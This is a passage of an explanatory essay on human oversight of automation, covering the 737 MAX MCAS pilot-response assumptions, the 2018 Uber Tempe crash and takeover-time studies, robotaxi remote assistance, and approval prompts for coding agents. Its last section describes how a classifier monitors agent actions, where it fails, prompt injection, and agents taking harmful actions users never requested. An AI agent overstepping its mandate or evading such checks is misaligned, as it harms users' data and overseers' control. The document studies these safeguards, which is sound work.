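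- A rule on trim requires an aircraft to remain controllable after the trim system has run for three seconds. At its normal rate, MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.81° in that time. A full low-speed activation lasted over nine seconds and moved it three times as far.
- FAA guidance on autopilots states that recognition should not normally count as less than one second, and that in a climb or cruise the recovery should not begin until at least three seconds after that.
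- The FAA's flight test guide assumes that a pilot will take "immediate action" to trim away heavy control forces, so that they do not last for any significant time.

The second of these is a minimum delay for tests. It stops a test pilot who knows what is coming from reacting unrealistically fast, but it is not evidence that an airline crew will be ready to act after four seconds. The third assumes the behaviour that the safety assessment needed to establish.

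Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, although its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed the crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is a political document as well as an investigation. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the report also found that Boeing learned that pilots might not diagnose the fault quickly but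 changed neither the design nor the training.

The flight recorders show what airline crews did on the two accident flights and on Lion Air flight 043. The aircraft in the first crash had flown flight 043 the evening before, with a different crew and the same fault.

| Pilots | Response | Time from start of activation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed crew | Recognise and react | About 4 s |
| Boeing test pilots, simulator | Diagnose and respond | More than 10 s |
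| Lion Air 043 | Pull back on the column | 2–3 s |
| | Switch off electric trim | 3 min 40 s, after 12 activations |
| Lion Air 610 | Pull back on the column | Under 2 s |
| | First use of electric trim | About 10 s |
| | Switch off electric trim | Never |
| Ethiopian 302 | First use of electric trim | About 12 s |
| | Switch off electric trim | After the second activation |

The safety assessment treated a pilot's first response and the diagnosis that follows as one quick step. Both Lion Air captains made the first response within the assumed time, pulling back when they felt the nose drop, as any pilot would without knowing the cause. But working out that something was repeatedly moving the stabilizer, and that they had to switch it off, took minutes or never happened.

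### Simultaneous alerts

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The bad sensor reading that triggered MCAS also triggered several alerts. As each aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake loudly to warn of a stall. Cockpit messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert.

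These alerts came while the flaps were still down, before MCAS could activate. When the nose first dropped, the crews were already dealing with what looked like an instrument problem. Lion Air 610's first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, but the controller's altitude reading came from the aircraft itself, so it was not an independent check. After the crew reported a flight-control problem, the controller gave them eight heading changes. They had not declared an emergency, and he did not treat the problem as one.

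The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow a person's attention and delay the most important action. Boeing expected pilots to notice the trim wheel, which spins beside them whenever the stabilizer moves, but KNKT suspects that the noise of the shaking control column drowned out the sound of the wheel.

The MAX was supposed to display an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the error after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for the next software update.

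### Diagnosis

Boeing expected pilots to identify an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault with a procedure that 737 pilots memorize. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed against it and did not resume for five seconds, which could make the problem seem solved. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also interrupted an electric nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing designed MCAS to override this feature, so a pilot's instinctive response no longer stopped the movement.

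The crew of Lion Air 043 had more help than a normal crew of two. An engineer had told the captain about the aircraft's earlier faults and its new angle-of-attack sensor, and a third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. Even so, MCAS activated 12 times before the captain cut off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the nose dropped again, which confirmed the diagnosis. The crew of the next flight may not have known that there had been a problem.

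### Checklist items from memory

Some emergency procedures begin with memory items, which are steps that pilots must recall without looking them up. Pilots have little working memory to spare in an emergency, so they have to know these steps from long practice. On Lion Air 610, the captain asked the first officer for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not perform them. About two minutes later the captain asked again without naming the procedure, and a minute after that the first officer asked which one he meant. Finding the page took roughly another minute, although the handbook lists it on the cover.

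Faster recall might not have led them to the cause. The checklist asks pilots to compare airspeed readings once the aircraft is trimmed and stable, which it never was. It also counts a reading as unreliable only if it is more than 20 knots out, and the two sides differed by about 15. The procedure that would have stopped MCAS was the one for a runaway stabilizer, and its memory items are useful only to someone who has already made the diagnosis:

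1. Hold the control column firmly.
2. Disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle.
3. Set the two stabilizer trim switches to "cutout".
4. Trim by hand.

Boeing did not repeat this procedure in the training for pilots moving to the MAX, because it considered it unchanged.

### Trim and physical force

During the last six minutes of Lion Air 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept the aircraft under control for most of that period by trimming back each time. Then he handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The next activation lasted 8 seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6, and later activations lowered it further.

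By the end he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force (about 46 kilograms), and the aircraft was still descending. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short time with both hands, 50 with one hand, and 10 for longer periods. Boeing had reasoned that a pilot could counter an activation with the column alone, which might be true for one activation but not for the combined effect of several.

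The Ethiopian crew did reach the right procedure. They discussed the cutout switches after the second MCAS activation and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. They could then move the stabilizer only by turning the trim wheel by hand, and air loads at high speed can make the wheel too stiff to turn. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the switches were probably no longer at cutout. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft began its final dive.

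### Why the simulator tests could not validate the assumption

Boeing tested the hazard in a MAX simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop, all of which pointed to the stabilizer. Boeing did not simulate a failed angle-of-attack sensor, so the column did not shake and no messages appeared.

In service, a false sensor reading caused the alerts and the activation at the same time. The simulator tests measured only how pilots respond to an unwanted stabilizer movement with nothing else going on. Testing more pilots would have measured that response more precisely, but it would not have shown how crews respond when the alerts occur too.

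The tests were also better suited to checking recovery than recognition. According to KNKT, Boeing let the movement run to its limit and beyond before the pilots acted. Such a test can show that the aircraft is still controllable at that point, but not how long an unsuspecting crew would take to understand the fault. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully trim out each one.

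It is unclear how thoroughly Boeing tested the higher limit. According to one passage of KNKT's report, pilots tried the full low-speed activation in the simulator and rated it as minor, but according to another, Boeing never simulated the full 2.5°.

A better test would have simulated a failure of the sensor itself during take-off, with radio calls, and used airline pilots who did not know what to expect. The rules already required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive and to make alerts understandable when several occur at once. But the NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly and did not explain how to account for multiple alerts.

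### Did the crews and the mechanics cause the accidents?

Boeing's assessment was one of several things that went wrong. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, and describes Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the others.

The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was misaligned by about 21°. The engineer who fitted it said it had passed its installation test, but he had not recorded the readings, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing ran the same test on a sensor deliberately misaligned by 33°, the sensor failed. A properly performed test would therefore probably have caught the fault.

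The captain of Lion Air 043 then flew on to Jakarta with his column shaking all the way, a decision that KNKT calls highly unusual. In the technical log he reported the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking column or the runaway stabilizer. The next crew did not discuss the faults he had logged. Their first officer's training records showed earlier trouble with aircraft handling and identifying checklists.

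Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered on the Ethiopian flight. The Ethiopian bureau published its final report in December 2022. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, accused the bureau of ignoring or suppressing information from the flight recorders. Some of those involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role than the design. The bureau attributed the sensor failure to an electrical fault, but the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

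BEA (2023) accepted the Ethiopian conclusions on MCAS's contribution to the accident, but wanted more analysis of what the crew did between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS activation. The NTSB's 2019 report does not settle the question of the crew's actions either, because it did not analyse them, as the agency's chairman told the press.

The evidence suggests that better maintenance would probably have prevented the Lion Air crash, and that a better-prepared crew might have survived either fault. But this does not justify the safety assessment, because none of the three crews that faced this fault responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. Airlines employ pilots of varying skill, and mechanics sometimes make mistakes, so an assessment that is valid only when everyone performs well leaves out the conditions in which a crew is most likely to need protection.

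### What changed afterwards

The FAA's first response relied on pilots again. On 7 November 2018 it ordered a change to the flight manual that described the signs of a false activation and told crews to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. MCAS still used one sensor and could activate repeatedly when the Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

Regulators then grounded the MAX, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the column. The "AOA DISAGREE" message now works on every MAX, and pilots practise the relevant failures in a simulator. These changes make a false activation less likely. They also give the crew more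 time to diagnose one, because the pilots can still control the aircraft.

In seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers reassess airliners other than the MAX wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to consider every possible alert in doing so. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts sound together.

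In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA also revised its general rule on system safety assessments. The new version, in force since September 2024, deals mainly with hidden faults that leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. It does not prescribe a test of how quickly pilots recognise a fault.

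## Watching an automated car: the 2018 Tempe crash and takeover experiments

Boeing's safety assessment relied on two trained pilots to counter a fault within seconds. Uber relied on a similar response from a single employee behind the wheel of each automated test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road.

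The car was a Volvo XC90 with driving software that Uber was still developing. It could follow a mapped route by itself. The operator in the driver's seat was on the loop and had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's log and video of the operator. The table shows both on one timeline.

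| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that she will travel along the next lane | |
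| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around her, and starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
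| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software did not predict that she would keep walking. It discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so after each change it had no record of her movement. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk unless it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians. Uber trained its operators to look out for such people, using motorised dummies on a closed course, so it knew about this hazard and had, in effect, left it to the operator.

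Uber added the pause because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The pause applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that began very abruptly. During the one-second pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert when the pause began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

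Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking would therefore have removed most or all of its speed, even allowing for the time brakes take to build up force. Instead, the car covered about 19 of those 22 metres during the pause.

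The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the system also avoided the impact or greatly reduced its speed.

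### The operator's time budget

Dashcam footage shows Herzberg for only about two seconds. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much better lit than it looks in the video, and nothing would have blocked the operator's view.

The NTSB calculated how soon an attentive driver would have had to brake fully to stop in time, using two starting points. At first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was leaving a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. From then, the driver would have had 3.5 seconds to begin braking fully. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight, about 74 metres away, and the driver would have had 1.9 seconds.

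These figures seem to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left before impact. But a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would at full speed in the same time, so the operator had slightly longer to start braking. At 20 metres per second, full braking takes about 22 metres, which leaves (74 − 22) / 20 = 2.6 seconds from the start of the straight, or about 4.3 seconds from first detection. The NTSB's overall estimate of 2 to 4 seconds is close to this range.

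An ordinary driver who sees a pedestrian in the road will brake, but an operator must first work out whether the car is going to. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. If the car normally slows at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop from this speed. An operator who waits to see whether it starts braking then has (67 − 22) / 20, or a little over 2 seconds, to notice that it hasn't and brake fully. That might be enough for someone who is watching Herzberg with a foot over the brake. The operator in Tempe looked up with about one second left, when even an instant emergency stop would probably not have prevented the collision.

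### How Uber came to rely on one person

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more test cars. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. In the NTSB's view, a second person could spot hazards and remind the first to pay attention.

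The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. She had no reprimands and had received a reward for her performance. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

A camera recorded this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. Uber's video reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 had identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy. The company retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

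The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of a system that rarely fails. It also cited Herzberg's impairment by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Research the agency reviewed suggests that complacency gets worse as automation gets more reliable.

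Streaming a show is a deliberate breach of the rules, so the vigilance decrement alone cannot explain it. But the 18 earlier cases made such a breach foreseeable. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react, and that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Together, these findings count against a test programme that relied on one person's attention as the last protection for a pedestrian.

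When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited its speed to 25 mph. It removed the braking pause and kept Volvo's emergency system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### How long a takeover takes

In a car with Level 2 automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver monitors the road. With Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. Experiments usually measure takeover time from this request, or from when a hazard becomes visible, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

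*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The 520 reported mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is a poor measure of how fast they could have acted.

Comparisons within the same studies show what delays people:

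| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound added to a visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound are based on five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because most drivers do not respond as fast as they physically can. When drivers have more time, they check their mirrors or adjust their posture before taking over, so a longer takeover can be safer. Because drivers get faster with practice, experiments with repeated takeovers may underestimate how long an unprepared driver would need.

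Response times have a long tail, which pulls the mean above the median. In 14 studies that reported both, the mean was about 1.123 times the median, so a mean of 2.72 seconds implies a median of about 2.4. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data of this kind, then

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

and σ, which measures the spread, is about 0.48. The slowest 5 percent of drivers would then take longer than 2.42 × e^(1.645 × 0.48), or about 5.3 seconds. At 130 km/h, which is 36.1 metres per second, the car covers these distances before the driver does anything:

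| Driver | Takeover time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.4 s | 87 m |
| Slower than 95 percent | 5.3 s | 193 m |
| Slower than 99 percent | 7.4 s | 268 m |

Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car would need roughly another 80 metres to stop. The slow times are estimates, and an urgent hazard would probably shorten them. However, nearly all the studies used simulators, and the reported means left out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

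### Regaining control without understanding the road

Takeover time ends when the driver acts, whether or not the action is sensible. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured how long people need to regain situation awareness. Thirty-four participants watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then placed the cars on a diagram. They judged the number of cars around them more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

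A second experiment added an obstacle, a car slowing to a standstill ahead. After watching for 9 seconds, participants chose correctly between braking, steering left, steering right and doing nothing in only 75 percent of the dangerous scenes. In one-second clips, the hazard kept them from checking the rear-view mirror. These times are only a rough guide, because participants watched clips instead of driving and the diagram also tested their memory. Even so, they are much longer than the usual takeover time. At 130 km/h, a driver with a median response would be steering for at least 4.6 seconds, or about 165 metres, before reaching the lower end of Lu's range.

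Some drivers also act before using the information in front of them. In *Participants’ Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies*, Usai, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had 24 people play Tetris in a simulated automated car until it signalled them to take over. In one scene, a broken-down vehicle blocked the middle lane of a motorway, the left lane was full of traffic, and the right lane was empty. One version of the display showed a red wall on the left and a green arrow to the right, yet three of the eight people who saw it steered left and crashed.

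Two of the three changed lanes immediately, which Usai and colleagues interpret as trading accuracy for speed. The third looked around first, so some participants may instead have missed or misunderstood the display. The design could also have contributed, because the cues disappeared as soon as a participant took over, so those who acted fastest had the least time to see them. Three crashes are too few to show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason not to judge a warning only by how quickly people respond.

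### What the car must do if nobody responds

The same experiment compared three ways of handing over control. In the simplest version, the automation switched off when it issued the takeover request, whether or not the driver was ready. In 8 of 18 encounters with this version, the driver did little or nothing with the controls and crashed. In the other two versions, the car kept control until the driver acted and could bring itself to a safe stop if the driver didn't. The same kind of crash happened in 1 of 30 encounters with these versions.

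UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the international rule for Level 3 lane keeping on motorway-type roads, also requires the car to keep driving. UNECE is the United Nations body that maintains these vehicle rules. In outline, the car must:

1. Issue a transition demand, its term for a takeover request, and continue to control speed and steering. If the driver does not respond, the warning must intensify within 4 seconds.
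2. Begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre if there is still no response, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, in general at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
3. Make an emergency manoeuvre by itself whenever a collision is imminent, braking as hard as necessary.

A severe fault can justify starting the minimum-risk manoeuvre earlier. The third requirement is roughly the opposite of Uber's design, in which the car withheld emergency braking to give a person time to act.

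The first version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres during the 10-second wait. It then needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop if it slows at 4 metres per second squared. A car that gets no response must therefore be able to drive safely for about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after requesting a takeover. If it can only stop in its lane, it also becomes an obstacle to the traffic behind.

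By the estimate above, more than 99 percent of drivers would have touched the controls within 10 seconds, although many might still not understand the traffic around them. The rule protects well against a driver who does not respond, but less well against one who grabs the wheel after two seconds and steers into another car. UNECE also requires the car's screens to stop showing films or other distractions once the car issues a transition demand. This requirement does not cover a phone in the driver's hand, and handheld devices are among the largest causes of delay.

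### Driver monitoring

A driver-monitoring system uses a camera or other sensors to judge whether the driver is ready. The checks depend on the driver's job. Under Regulation 157 a driver may be reading, so the system checks for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate movement. Drivers using Level 2 automation have to watch the road, as did the drivers of Uber's test cars. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

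Such a system would very probably have detected the Tempe operator's long glances at her phone. It is less useful when a driver watches the road but expects the car to handle whatever is there. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested this on a track in 2018. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel while highly reliable automation drove. At the end, the automation did not respond to an obstacle ahead, either another vehicle or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking straight at it. Telling drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility did not prevent these crashes.

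In Lu's final experiment, 41 drivers in a simulator received a "monitoring request" 12 seconds before reaching a pedestrian crossing. If people then stepped into the road, a takeover request followed 5 seconds before the car would have hit them. Compared with a takeover request alone, the earlier prompt brought drivers' eyes back to the road and improved their takeovers. Drivers also reported a lower workload and more trust in the system.

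The prompt told drivers when to look and gave them several extra seconds, so the improvement does not show that a general reminder to watch the road would work as well. Such a prompt also depends on the car's software predicting where trouble is likely. That is possible at a mapped crossing, but it would not have helped with Herzberg, because the software did not predict that she would cross. Driver monitoring is still useful because a driver who isn't looking can hardly respond at all. But Victor's results mean that a car maker cannot assume that every driver whose eyes are on the road will brake.

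### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, for example at an unusual road closure, it can request advice from a remote assistant. According to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, Waymo, the largest US operator, says its cars start these requests and can reject the advice. Waymo's staff do not continuously watch live video.

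Companies give their staff different amounts of control. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told Senator Markey's office that its assistants can only offer information or advice. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, according to TechYes (2026).

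Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), but have since relaxed the rule. Waymo's cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, which is less than 1.8 minutes per ride even without breaks. They can answer occasional questions but could not supervise every ride.

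The ratio does not show how busy the assistants are. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies questioned by Senator Ed Markey disclosed how often its staff intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the assistants' workload or judge whether 70 people are enough.

The median one-way network delay between Waymo's cars and its remote assistance centres is reportedly about 150 milliseconds for centres in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At the longer delay, a message and its reply would take about half a second, during which a car at the speed of the Tempe car would travel 10 metres. The time the assistant needs to understand the scene matters more. If that takes 10 seconds, which is within the range Lu found for unfamiliar scenes, the car would travel another 200 metres before the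 assistant answered. A remote assistant therefore cannot protect a pedestrian who steps into the road.

An assistant who sees only part of the scene may also approve a bad move, so the car has to keep checking for hazards after it receives an answer. All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but Senator Markey's office (2026) says that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

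The car also has to be safe while it waits for a reply, which could take much longer than usual. Suppose a power cut knocks out a city's traffic lights and 5 percent of a 3,000-car fleet ask for help at once. If 70 assistants each need a minute per request, the last of the 150 cars wait two minutes before anyone looks at their requests, and a failed phone network could leave them waiting indefinitely. Each car needs to find a place to stop without human help, preferably where it does not block a junction or a fire engine.

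## Approving what a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands on a computer. Unlike a car in traffic, which cannot wait long for a remote assistant, the agent can pause before any action until its user answers, so the user's reaction time hardly matters. The user's attention matters much more, because the agent may pause hundreds of times.

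### Why a long session produces so many prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Each of these requests is an approval gate.

The agent works in short steps because each step depends on the result of the one before. To fix a failing test, it might run the test, edit the faulty function, install a missing library and run the test again. A job with 20 steps can produce 20 approval prompts, and ten such jobs in a day can produce 200.

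A load like this leads to approval fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Other users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In another 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

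Many users also write rules that let certain commands through automatically. These pre-authorised responses are safe only if they are narrow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and that most of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

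Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others. Knowing the risk evidently did not make them careful, though the difference may arise because the heaviest users hear about more incidents.

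### The planted command

Anthropic has replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check called auto mode. Before making it the default, the company compared it with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm, and the vendor recorded whether the tester did.

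The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped 6. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

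If either a person or the automatic check could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to the check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. People caught 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 6 of the 116 it missed, or 5 percent, so the two tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of those 116.

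This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the check in place. If they saw far fewer prompts, they might read each one more carefully. They might also assume that the check had already removed anything serious, which would be automation bias. The experiment tested neither possibility.

People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change. Their decline was much steeper than in Mackworth's clock test, although some of it could come from differences between people, since testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner.

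### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in a workspace set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. This may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The result shows that people can overlook an obviously dangerous command, but the rate might be quite different among developers working on their own code.

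The experiment also did not compare false alarms, meaning harmless actions that were blocked. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, so we also need the false alarm rate to judge auto mode. Anthropic has separate data on this from an earlier version.

That version let the agent read files and edit code inside the project without further checks. Most other actions went to a classifier, a language model that decided whether to block them. It received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not influence its decision. A fast first stage flagged suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecked them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent had to stop and ask the user.

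| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the first stage alone catches about 9 of them and blocks roughly 850 harmless actions. Both stages together catch about 8 and block about 40 harmless actions. Adding the second stage lets through about one more dangerous action but avoids about 800 interruptions. Five out of six of the remaining blocks are still unnecessary.

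With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later, so they can't be used to compare the classifier with people. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark with a similar result, in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

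Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but a language model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

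In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not keep people safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Willison doubts that any check could stop a malicious software package whose setup instructions look ordinary. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

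Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

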